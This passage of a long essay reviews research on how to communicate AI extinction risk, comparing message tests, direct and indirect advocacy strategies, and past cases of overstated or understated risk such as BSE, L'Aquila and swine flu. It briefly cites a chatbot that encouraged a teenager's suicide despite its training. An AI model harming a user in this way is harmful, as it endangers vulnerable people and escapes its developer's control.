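Three messages are also very few to represent a whole theme. One of the mental health messages, written in the voice of someone who had used AI as a therapist, did so badly that it dragged down the theme's average. Excluding that message, people picked the mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. Better-written extinction messages might have scored higher too, though probably not high enough to reach the top.

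Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, whose stated aim is to mobilise the public to demand rules for AI. They had already argued on psychological grounds that extinction was the wrong theme, and they present the survey as confirmation. This is a good reason for other researchers to repeat the survey. But they take the risk of extinction seriously themselves, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail.

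Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, came closer to measuring action. It registered its plans in advance, then randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about AI's harms, testing 11 arguments. The organisation reports in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global* that AI's environmental effects were most closely linked to willingness to act and that extinction came last. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives some of the scores on an index of willingness to act: 100 for the environment, 58 for job losses and 14 for extinction.

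The researchers probably scaled the index so that the best argument scored 100. If so, the extinction argument's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act, or that the argument was a seventh as effective as the environmental one. The order of the arguments is more informative than the distances between them.

Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is much better evidence than a stated intention, but the figure combines people who read different arguments, so it doesn't show which argument persuaded people to sign. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but that doesn't prove making people angrier would make them act. People already inclined to protest may have been angrier about what they read.

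In its funding proposal for this trial, *How to mobilize people on AI risk* (Manifund), Social Change Lab promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. The proposal listed the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's recent donors. That fund has since given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI, so the result suits it very well. Registering the plans in advance makes it harder to bend the analysis towards a preferred result, but it can't ensure that the researchers wrote all 11 arguments equally well.

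Still, two teams using different methods in different countries both found that extinction came last. Their results differ more on jobs, which came first in the American ranking but well behind the environment in the British trial. The American ranking included no environmental messages, which may explain part of the difference.

### Making the danger concrete

Messages about jobs or data centres may do well because people can picture what they describe. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment that Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis. Each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition or a harmful chatbot. Half the stories followed one victim, and the others described the same problems with statistics.

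People were more concerned after reading either kind of story, but stories about a victim raised concern more. Readers also rated those stories as more vivid, which statistically accounted for the extra concern. Everyone read about some AI risk, so part of the overall rise could come from asking people the same questions twice. The comparison between the two kinds of story is therefore more trustworthy than the overall rise.

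The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed with AI. It was set in an imagined future, while the others came from news reports, so a danger can seem vivid before it has happened. Extinction is harder to write about this way, because a story that lets readers grieve for one victim leaves out the deaths of everyone else, which distinguish extinction from a poisoning.

A real incident may help people accept a warning about something larger. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August, in which people used a dial to record their reactions as they listened to a message. In the first round, the script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

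For the second round, the company replaced those warnings with an account of the break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like fearmongering in the first round now seemed plausible, which is what one would expect if people distrust executives but accept an example. The company spoke to conservatives and liberals separately in both rounds.

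Focus groups can suggest an explanation like this but can't establish it. The company gives no figures for the size of the change, and it altered other parts of the script at the same time, such as by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made some sceptics more receptive. In the first round, people favoured the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

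Making a danger feel close doesn't always change what people want done about it. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The As-If Machine*, using cuts to science funding and cyberattacks on satellites rather than AI risk. Some participants spent a few minutes using an AI system to help them write a story about how the event would affect their own lives. Others read a ready-made story on the same subject.

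The personal story made the risk feel closer by about the same amount in both experiments (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations more than the ready-made one). But it raised support for the related policy by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites and only 0.16 for science funding. The researchers had expected a bigger effect for satellites because they are less politically divisive. If that is the reason, personal stories about AI may work less well as the parties disagree more about it.

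### How to test for desensitisation

Researchers did not warn the same people again on a later day in any of these studies, so the studies could not detect desensitisation. The results could mislead a campaigner who plans to repeat a message for months, because the text that works best on first reading might also lose its effect soonest.

Researchers can follow up with people weeks after an experiment. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 workers received tasks from either a human manager or an algorithm. Weeks later, the researchers asked them about the use of AI in public policy and found that the experience had made little difference to their answers. The experiment didn't test warnings, but researchers could use a similar design to do so.

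Suppose researchers recruit people to read one short article a week for nine weeks. For the first eight weeks, a randomly chosen half read published warnings about extinction from AI, and the other half read articles on unrelated subjects. In the ninth week, the researchers randomly divide each half, giving some people a new warning and the rest an unrelated article. Then they invite everyone to sign a petition for AI regulation. The results in the table are invented.

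| First eight articles | Signed after a warning in week nine | Signed after an unrelated article in week nine | Response to the last warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated subjects | 12% | 6% | 6 points |
| Warnings | 13% | 11% | 2 points |

The last warning adds six points among people who hadn't read the others, but only two among people who had, so the earlier warnings weakened the response to it. Yet people who read all nine are the most likely to sign, because the first eight had a lasting effect. A campaign could therefore succeed even while desensitising its audience. To detect both effects, an experiment has to measure the effect of the last warning as well as the total effect of all nine.

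The weaker response would still need explaining, since the first eight warnings might simply have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion. Researchers could investigate by changing the ninth warning for some of the participants:

- If a new layout restores the response, people had probably habituated to the old one.
- If the same argument works when it comes from someone else, they had probably stopped trusting the first speaker.
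- If they ignore AI but respond to a warning about pandemics, they may be tired of the subject.
- If only new evidence moves them, they had probably taken in the old evidence and were right not to react to it again.

The researchers should also record how long people spend on each article, because people can stay concerned while paying less attention, as the students in the app-store experiment did.

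Such an experiment would need about 6,000 people if eight earlier warnings halved the effect of the ninth. In the meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations, so the researchers would be looking for a difference of about 0.145 between the two responses. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance, they would need about 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.145² ≈ 1,500 people in each of the four groups. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than 6,000 people, though not for nine weeks. Measuring people's views at the start would reduce the number needed somewhat, while testing several versions of the ninth warning would increase it.

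In a year like 2026, people in the unrelated-subjects group would see warnings about AI in the news anyway. This would make the two groups more alike than the researchers intended, so the experiment would tend to underestimate desensitisation.

Dropouts could have the same effect if the people most tired of the warnings were the most likely to leave, as may have happened in the study of vaccine messages. To limit this, researchers could hold back most of the payment until the ninth week and invite everyone to the final session, including people who had stopped reading in the third week.

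## Should communicators speak of extinction directly or begin with nearer harms?

People who want to reduce the risk from AI disagree about what to tell the public first. Some want to say plainly that AI could kill everyone, while others want to begin with harms that people already worry about, such as job loss or children becoming attached to chatbots. Extinction came last in the message tests, which favours beginning with the nearer harms. But those tests didn't show what laws each message would lead to, or whether people would later feel deceived.

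### Saying it plainly

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, urges people to say what they actually believe. Soares thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker, so they are more likely to take extinction seriously if you treat it as an obvious and serious threat than if you seem embarrassed to mention it.

Soares also denies that milder concerns persuade people more easily. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity and that this could start in as little as three years.

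Soares also argues that when advocates soften their reasons, the resulting laws are weak and politicians become suspicious. His example is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to propose stricter rules. One drafter took the veto as a sign that the bill was already slightly too controversial. Soares thinks politicians never understood what the bill was for. Senator Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance, for example, spoke of AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry. Soares considers this a natural mistake, because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for something as mild as annual safety reports.

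That description makes the bill sound weaker than it was, since the bill also required developers to be able to shut their models down. As Soares admits, the veto fits both explanations. A commenter asked whom a stronger bill would have won over, since AI companies and investors had lobbied against even this one. Soares answered that he remembers expecting a more explicit bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public debate. So he and the drafter partly disagreed about what the bill should achieve.

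In 2025, California passed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Its passage shows that a modest bill can succeed, but the law is close to the kind of reporting requirement that Soares finds inadequate.

Soares's other evidence is the praise that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* received before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. They also approached elected officials and people working in AI, most of whom declined to comment, although some officials praised it privately. One commenter objected that the published endorsements were probably just the strongest lines. Soares also has no comparison with a gentler book, which the same people might have liked just as much.

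Another commenter warned that if you act as though a disputed claim were obvious, listeners may wonder whether you think they are idiots. Soares replied that he wants speakers to stop being ashamed of their views, not to pretend to be certain. People can follow his advice without sharing his estimate of the risk. Someone who puts it at 25% can say so without apology. But one commenter with roughly that estimate would not simply call for AI development to stop, because a badly planned stop could make matters worse.

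### Starting closer to home

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that politicians will stand up to a rich industry only if voters care a great deal, and that voters care more about jobs and children than about extinction. If campaigners build pressure over jobs and children, legislators may pass laws that also reduce catastrophic risk.

For example, suicides that followed conversations with chatbots could lead legislators to require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers on a system that might escape human control. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into a single cause, "the environment".

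Some campaigners already begin with nearer harms. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) quotes John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about AI. Sherman's main concern is extinction, but he says "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, calls job losses, surveillance and data centres the "symptoms" of a deeper problem, which he sees as a set of unaccountable investors and executives who are gathering enormous power.

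That diagnosis may help unite a coalition, but it changes the problem. If the problem is who owns AI, public ownership might solve it, but a publicly owned laboratory could still lose control of a superintelligence.

Nearer harms draw more people. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, about 300 people came to the biggest protest the campaign group PauseAI had ever held, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition is easier than marching, but the petitioners also stopped the data centre.

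### Does the support carry over?

A former PauseAI organiser, commenting on Soares's post, now thinks extinction should be at the front of everything PauseAI does. The organiser once expected people who joined a campaign over jobs to start worrying about extinction too, much as people who give up meat for the climate often come to care about animals. But when the organiser persuaded the administrators of "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group with 80,000 members, to share PauseAI's material, nobody responded. Campaigns about copyright didn't get much attention either.

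This is one person's account of a few attempts, and better material might have been more effective. But some potential allies have already heard the extinction argument and rejected it. A commenter on *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* thinks the risk is massively overblown and would join only a movement that also cared about the harms AI is doing now. Such a person could help pass a law without changing their mind about extinction.

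The strategy then depends on whether laws against nearer harms can expand to govern the most advanced AI. The post's main precedent is Britain's Online Safety Act, which followed the death of Molly Russell, a girl whose father campaigned against the harmful content that Instagram had shown her. The Act went far beyond that problem, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. This shows that a law can expand, but so far the Act has expanded only from one kind of online harm to others. The post concedes that the step to the most advanced AI is "unproven".

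Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that concern about nearer harms will lead by itself to concern about extinction. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, he points out that a group worried about jobs has no good reason to back a law on catastrophic risk when it could have one that deals only with jobs. In *AI & Child Safety*, he adds that age limits mostly shift the blame, because a company can say that a child got around them or that the parents were negligent.

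California's record fits his view fairly well. In the same session, legislators passed SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risk, and a separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243. They were willing to act on both problems, but the chatbot law did not address catastrophic risk.

Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* suggests a more useful kind of child-safety law. The researcher Livingstone wants companies to design safer products instead of teaching children to distrust them. Adults would benefit too, since chatbots can manipulate them through flattery. A company that had to prove its chatbot didn't manipulate people would at least have to work on how the system behaves, which an age check doesn't address.

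In spring 2026, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed banning new data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its profits and keep electricity bills down. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* notes that Sanders spoke about extinction at length when announcing the bill. Ocasio-Cortez also used the word "existential", but for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. The article describes safety advocates as "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. If the coalition had to bargain, it might drop the safety advocates' demands first.

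Campaigners can test a proposed law by asking whether it would still reduce the risk of extinction if the nearer harm disappeared. Requiring independent tests of AI systems for dangerous abilities would meet this standard, but banning chatbots for children would not, even if there are other good reasons to support a ban.

### Keeping the main reason quiet

Starting with jobs is not dishonest, since a speaker can care about both unemployment and extinction and has to mention one first. But a speaker who wants a law mainly because of extinction misleads people by letting them believe it is about something else. Every sentence may be true, but listeners would judge the proposal differently if they knew why the speaker wanted it.

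Soares thinks people often notice when a communicator talks about nearer harms but is mainly worried about extinction. He also worries that a legislator who has spent a year hearing from a communicator about terrorists with AI-designed weapons may be exasperated to learn that the communicator was really worried about everyone dying.

Opponents can make this accusation even when the purpose is stated openly. In Utah, a Republican-sponsored bill, HB 286, combined protections for children with rules for the companies that train the most powerful models. According to an opinion piece in Deseret News (2026), the White House opposed the bill despite having promised that its campaign against state AI laws would spare child-safety rules. Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*, a partisan attack on the bill, called the child-safety framing "mere window dressing". Supporters could answer that anyone could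 read the other rules in the text, an answer unavailable to a campaigner who had talked only about children.

*AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a forum post, recommends that advocates look for common ground with unions, churches and other movements while being open about having their own agenda. Being open may lose them some support, but only from people who wouldn't have given it if they had known about the agenda.

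### Who listens to a direct warning?

Speaking directly about extinction can seem to work better than it does when the audience already agrees. After the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied, 96% of respondents said that existential risk from AI should be a global priority, but this audience was already unusually worried before the talk. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that AI safety campaigners make a similar mistake, expecting warnings of mortal danger to move the public because the campaigners were moved by them.

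This matters less to someone who needs to persuade only a few hundred people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits ControlAI, a campaign group with three full-time staff, with getting over a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. A lobbyist can answer each legislator's doubts in person, which isn't possible with a slogan. The post's author therefore wants groups like ControlAI to keep talking about catastrophe, and mass campaigns to begin with something else.

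Campaigns about nearer harms also attract people whom those harms affect directly. Many opponents of a data centre live near it, and they may lose interest if the company builds it elsewhere.

### What September 2026 adds

In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that engaging the public directly on existential risk might not be a viable strategy. Ten months later, Jacob Coxon did so in a post that drew more than 100 million views. A direct warning can therefore reach a very large audience, but it isn't clear why this one did.

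Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the moment with two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. Lichtenberg's main explanation for the moment's reach is that Americans had meanwhile turned against data centres. Polls first showed majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents in one survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing.

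If this is right, worries about nearer harms had prepared people to hear about extinction, as the indirect strategy predicts. But those worries came mostly from local residents, not from AI safety campaigners who planned to bring up extinction later, and someone still had to state the larger danger directly.

Supporters of plain speaking could point out that Coxon used blunter words than Leike or Sharma. Coxon charged that two named companies were "gambling with our lives", while Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and Sharma warned that "the world is in peril". Luck may have mattered as well. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A small accident can start a cascade, and the claim it spreads may be true or false.

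Reaching a large audience also doesn't organize it to act politically. Fortune (2026) complains that Coxon addressed the main call to action to other AI researchers, leaving people on social media to suggest calling legislators. Ted Cruz, whom Soares had quoted resisting regulation, now called the risk "scary as hell". That supports Soares's claim that politicians can take in a direct warning, though it doesn't commit Cruz to voting for anything. But The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that the Defense Department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed the alarm as a "doom loop".

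Researchers could test the indirect strategy by comparing places where people had fought over a data centre before Coxon's post with similar places where they hadn't. If the strategy works, support for laws on catastrophic risk should have risen more in the first group after the post.

### Frighten first, qualify later

Some people who worry about AI propose a third approach, which is to shock the public with a simple message, exaggerating if necessary, and add the qualifications once people are paying attention. They complain that when *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attracted attention, more cautious colleagues wasted it by explaining that they weren't so sure everyone would die.

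A first message should be short. "Many AI researchers think AI could kill everyone" leaves out a great deal, but the speaker can add the rest later without contradicting it. Someone who puts the risk at 20% but says that AI *will* kill everyone will have to take that back when they give their estimate. Until then, they are asking people to act on a belief they don't hold themselves.

Soares does not recommend this. He judges speakers by whether they name the central problem as they see it. By that standard, he can honestly use the title of his book, but a colleague who thinks humanity will probably survive could not.

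The plan also assumes that the audience moves from the first stage to the second together. But some people never hear the qualifications, and journalists and opponents hear both versions and can quote one against the other. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post, warns that overstated certainty gives listeners an easy excuse to decide that the speaker is the idiot. Busy people won't wait to hear the assumptions behind a claim of near-certain doom.

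A few people may also act before they hear the qualifications. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Transformer reports that the man arrested for it had written about existential risk from AI. We can't conclude from one case that warnings cause violence, and decades of dire warnings about the climate have not led to many attacks on oil executives. Still, campaigners have less of an excuse if somebody acts on a frightening claim that the campaigners themselves didn't believe.

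### Combining the two

The direct and indirect approaches are compatible if a speaker is willing to say the same things to every audience. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* advises people to start with values they share with the listener and then speak plainly about catastrophe. The former PauseAI organiser describes a protest over safety commitments that the organiser believes Google DeepMind had broken. The alleged breach was the news hook, but the signs and speeches gave extinction as a main reason to care about it.

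Some nearer harms lead to the subject of extinction more naturally than others. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to commit suicide even though its developer trained it not to, that is a small example of a company failing to control its own system, and a speaker can go on to ask what would happen with a far more capable one. Job losses may win more attention, but an AI that replaces an accountant is doing what its owner wants, so a speaker who starts there still has to explain how people could lose control of AI.

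Coalitions can work in a similar way. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that PauseAI US welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they support its proposed solutions. Members who care only about jobs therefore know what they are supporting. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab says the climate movement holds together because its factions agree on limiting warming, but she wonders whether groups concerned about AI could ever agree on a single goal.

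Combining warnings about extinction with warnings about nearer harms fails when different audiences hear incompatible claims. A campaigner can't tell artists that AI only copies what people have made and then tell senators that it may soon outwit humanity. Allies may also disagree about facts. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, gives the water use of data centres as an example. A safety group that thinks its allies exaggerate this water use shouldn't repeat their figures to keep their support.

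Supporting a weak law can be consistent with believing that AI could kill everyone. One commenter on Soares's post compares people who do both to climate campaigners who want to end most carbon emissions but also support subsidies for solar power. Someone who fears extinction can back a bill that requires annual safety reports, as long as they also say that the reports won't be enough.

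## What does it cost to overstate a risk, and to understate it?

Nobody can state an uncertain risk exactly, so a speaker may make it sound smaller or larger than the evidence suggests. Understating a danger may lead people not to protect themselves, and overstating it may lead them to take precautions that do more harm than good. The speaker can lose the audience's trust either way. The best-documented cases don't support the common claim that one of these mistakes is always worse.

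### British beef

In 1986 British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a disease that destroys the brains of cattle. It resembled scrapie, a disease of sheep that doesn't seem to infect people. In 1989 an expert committee told the government that BSE was very unlikely to infect people either, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong.

The public mostly heard the first part. In May 1990, days after vets reported that a pet cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister offered his young daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras. The chief medical officer said everyone could safely eat British beef.

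On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people after all. A week later the European Union banned exports of British beef. The human form of the disease has since killed 178 people in Britain.

According to the BSE Inquiry's *Volume 1 Findings and Conclusions* (2000), the government never told the public that experts had changed their view of how likely human infection was, though it didn't conceal what scientists were learning about BSE. Some officials also said simply that beef was safe, without adding that this depended on slaughterhouses removing the brain, spinal cord and other risky tissues, as the law had required since 1989. These statements gave the impression that BSE couldn't infect people, which the Inquiry considered a significant reason why the public felt betrayed in 1996. That impression may also have made the precautions look like a formality.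 In 1995 inspectors found carcasses with pieces of spinal cord still attached.

The officials mostly believed what they were saying. The Independent quotes the Inquiry's finding that "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen". Many of the victims may have eaten infected meat before officials gave their most confident reassurances, so we can't blame those reassurances for most of the deaths, though they do help explain the loss of trust.

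### The tremors in L'Aquila

Small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila for months before a large one killed more than 300 people there on 6 April 2009. A local technician had been alarming residents with his own earthquake predictions, and the government had called a meeting of experts for 31 March, partly to calm people down.

That day Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, said that "the scientific community tells me there is no danger", because the small tremors were releasing energy. Seismologists called this scientifically unfounded. When an interviewer asked whether residents should relax with a glass of wine, De Bernardinis recommended a Montepulciano. Nature's *Italian court finds seismologists guilty of manslaughter* places the "no danger" remark in a television interview shortly before the meeting, while Scientific American's *Italian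 Seismologists on Trial for Manslaughter for Bad Quake Prediction* places it at a press conference afterwards. The remark doesn't appear in the minutes.

A series of small earthquakes makes a large one more likely, although the chance in any given week usually stays below 1%. The experts could have said that a large earthquake was improbable but more likely than usual, and that many of the city's old buildings might not survive one.

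*At Fault?* (Hall, 2011) describes a resident named Vittorini who remembered hearing that each shock made a major earthquake less likely, and persuaded his family to stay in their apartment. His wife and daughter died when it collapsed.

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter over 29 deaths, arguing that the victims would have left their homes if not for the information the seven gave. In 2012 a court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* reproduces the court's reasoning that this information was "the main, if not sole, factor" in the victims' decision to stay at home. That is a strong conclusion, since the court could not ask the victims why they stayed.

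The defendants were charged with assessing the risk badly and falsely reassuring the public, though many scientists abroad protested that the court had punished their colleagues for failing to predict an earthquake. Eos reports that an appeals court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

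### One wrong date

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, wrote in one paragraph of a nearly thousand-page report that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Rosenthal (2010), in *U.N. Panel's Glacier Warning Is Criticized as Exaggerated*, notes that the date caused great alarm because hundreds of millions of people in Asia rely on water from these glaciers.

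The IPCC took the date from a campaign group's report, which had taken it from a 1999 magazine article, and no peer-reviewed research supported it. When an Indian review found no sign of such rapid melting, the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed the review as "voodoo science".

In January 2010 the IPCC (2010) admitted that it had relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" and had not properly applied its own standards of evidence. It stood by its broader conclusion that glaciers would lose mass faster during the century, reducing water supplies. But the statement didn't mention 2035, the year by which its report had said Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear. MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010) had to rely on one of the panel's scientists to confirm which claim was wrong. AFP (2010) quotes Pachauri saying that even if "we slipped up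 on one number", the overwhelming evidence of climate change remained. He was right about the evidence, but the panel was also asking the public to trust its other numbers.

In surveys by Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues, the share of Americans who trusted scientists as a source of information on global warming fell from 83% in 2008 to 74% around the start of 2010. It is hard to blame the glacier mistake for this drop, because the second survey ended in the first days of January, before the mistake made headlines.

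A BBC News poll from February 2010 was better timed. It found that 75% of British adults thought the climate was changing, down from 83% the previous November. Of those who had heard about flaws in the science, 73% said the stories hadn't changed their view of the risks. People can misjudge what influenced them, and those three months also included a very cold winter and a scandal over climate scientists' stolen emails. The effect of the 2035 error alone was probably too small for these polls to detect.

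### Twelve years to save the planet

In October 2018 the IPCC reported that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. Newspapers took the earliest date and announced that the world had twelve years to prevent a catastrophe. A few months later the American politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said the world would end in twelve years if people didn't address climate change, though she later said nobody should have taken this literally.

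*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) accepts that a countdown means more to most people than a temperature or a quantity of carbon dioxide, and that it may have helped the youth climate movement grow. But the paper argues that a countdown also gives the false impression that disaster will strike suddenly at the deadline, when the effects of warming are more likely to be gradual and intermittent. If the date passes without an obvious disaster, people may become cynical and stop believing climate scientists.

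They also worry about what governments will do to meet a deadline. A government could redefine the target to let warming exceed 1.5°C for a while. It could also reflect sunlight back into space, which would cool the planet without reducing emissions. Either would seem to move the deadline while leaving the carbon dioxide in the air.

These are arguments about what might happen, and Asayama and colleagues don't measure whether deadlines have made anyone more cynical. The twelve years haven't run out, but an earlier deadline has passed. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) looks back at "Three years to safeguard our climate", an essay that seven prominent figures published in *Nature* in 2017. They wrote that if emissions kept rising or stayed level after 2020, the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement would become "almost unattainable".

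Emissions dropped during the pandemic and then rose to new records, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times. The prediction now looks fairly accurate for the stricter of the Paris goals. But someone who remembered only the title might think that time had run out and nothing had happened, or that it was too late to bother.

### A pandemic that didn't come

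In February 1976 an unfamiliar influenza virus infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. The government's vaccine advisers concluded that a pandemic was possible. All but one favoured vaccinating the population, and the remaining adviser wanted to make the vaccine and store it until it was needed.

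*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) gives an insider's account of what followed, since Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), which recommended the campaign. The CDC compared the danger with the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968 and deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic, but an official in another office raised the possibility of another 1918 with the White House. President Ford then announced the campaign at a press conference with the country's two most famous vaccine scientists beside him, and photographers later took pictures of him being vaccinated.

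The campaign vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. Unlike with Y2K, nobody could credit the precautions, because the virus had disappeared months before the first vaccinations. Doctors found more cases than expected of Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. The usual estimate is one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, or about 450 in all. The government stopped the campaign in December and dismissed Sencer two months later.

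Sencer and Millar have an interest in defending the decision, but a rough calculation supports them. Suppose there was a 2% chance of a pandemic that would kill 100,000 Americans, about as many as in 1957, and vaccination would have saved half of them. On average, the campaign would then have saved 1,000 lives. Its direct cost was $137 million, and the syndrome killed at most a few dozen people. Vaccinating everyone was reasonable compared with doing nothing. It looks much worse than storing the vaccine and watching for new cases, although officials feared that the virus would spread faster than they could vaccinate.

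Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* links the affair to an "enduring public backlash" against flu vaccination. If there was such a backlash, it eventually faded. The share of older Americans getting a flu vaccine each year roughly doubled between 1989 and the late 1990s, to over 60%.

### When is a precaution worth taking?

Weather forecasters use a rule to decide when a danger is likely enough to act on. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L that has probability p. If you take the precaution, you pay C whatever happens. If you don't, you lose p × L on average. The precaution is therefore worthwhile if p is greater than C / L.

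*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this cost-loss rule to the fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, answering the boy costs $60. If a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, ignoring him could cost $600. The boy should therefore call whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 60 / 600, or 10%, even if most of his calls are false alarms.

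The cost of overstating or understating a risk depends on who bears it. Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010) weighed the costs and benefits of evacuating L'Aquila and concluded that evacuation alone is rarely worth its cost, because the chance of a large earthquake is so low. But a family can sleep in its car for far less than it costs to empty a city. Some residents therefore had good reason to spend the night outside even if an evacuation order wasn't justified, and a false reassurance may have led them to stay indoors.

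Roulston and Smith then suppose that people become less willing to respond as false alarms become more common. In the simplest version of their model, all forecast probabilities are equally common, and the chance that people respond to a warning equals the lowest probability at which the forecaster will warn them. A forecaster who warns at 10% or above therefore gets a response 10% of the time and prevents about 10% of the losses. One who warns only at 58% or above prevents about 38%. If precautions cost almost nothing, 58% is the best threshold, even though under the ordinary rule the forecaster would warn at almost any probability.

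When high probabilities are rare, as they are for most disasters, a forecaster who waits for them will hardly ever give a warning, and in the model a higher threshold then has almost no benefit. So the model doesn't imply that people should wait for a 58% chance of extinction before warning anyone. Roulston and Smith prefer forecasters to state the probability and let people decide for themselves.

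### When the loss is everyone

Suppose that worldwide AI inspections would cost $100 billion and would certainly prevent extinction. If we value each life at $1 million, far less than American regulators use, eight billion lives are worth $8 quadrillion. C / L is 1 in 80,000, and anyone who thinks extinction is more likely than that should support the inspections. Counting future generations would lower the threshold further. A warning costs much less than the inspections, so the rule seems to favour warning about extinction at almost any probability.

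That is too permissive to be useful. Someone can imagine a way for almost any new technology to kill everyone, and nobody can reliably tell a probability of 1 in 80,000 from zero. The calculation goes wrong because it assumes the warning does almost no harm.

A warning can also do harm that is easily overlooked, by making people less likely to believe other warnings. Suppose, using invented figures, that one danger has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing extinction and another has a 5% chance, and that heeding a warning about either would halve its probability. If people have a 20% chance of heeding a warning about the first danger, giving it lowers the total risk by about one in a million. But if that warning makes people just one percentage point less likely to heed a warning about the second danger, it raises the risk by 250 in a million. The enormous value of L doesn't justify the first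 warning, because both dangers threaten extinction.

Overstating a risk can also lead to needless or badly designed precautions. The inspections might not prevent extinction, so we should count only how much they reduce the risk. If they lowered it from 5% to 4.9%, they would still easily pass the test. A measure that made extinction more likely would fail however little it cost. A ban could do this if only careful developers obeyed it, because the most powerful AI would be left to everyone else. Even a ban that worked might cause deaths by delaying medical treatments.

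### Distress, fatalism and hostility

Frightening people also does harm in itself. In a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, published in 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives, and 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed".

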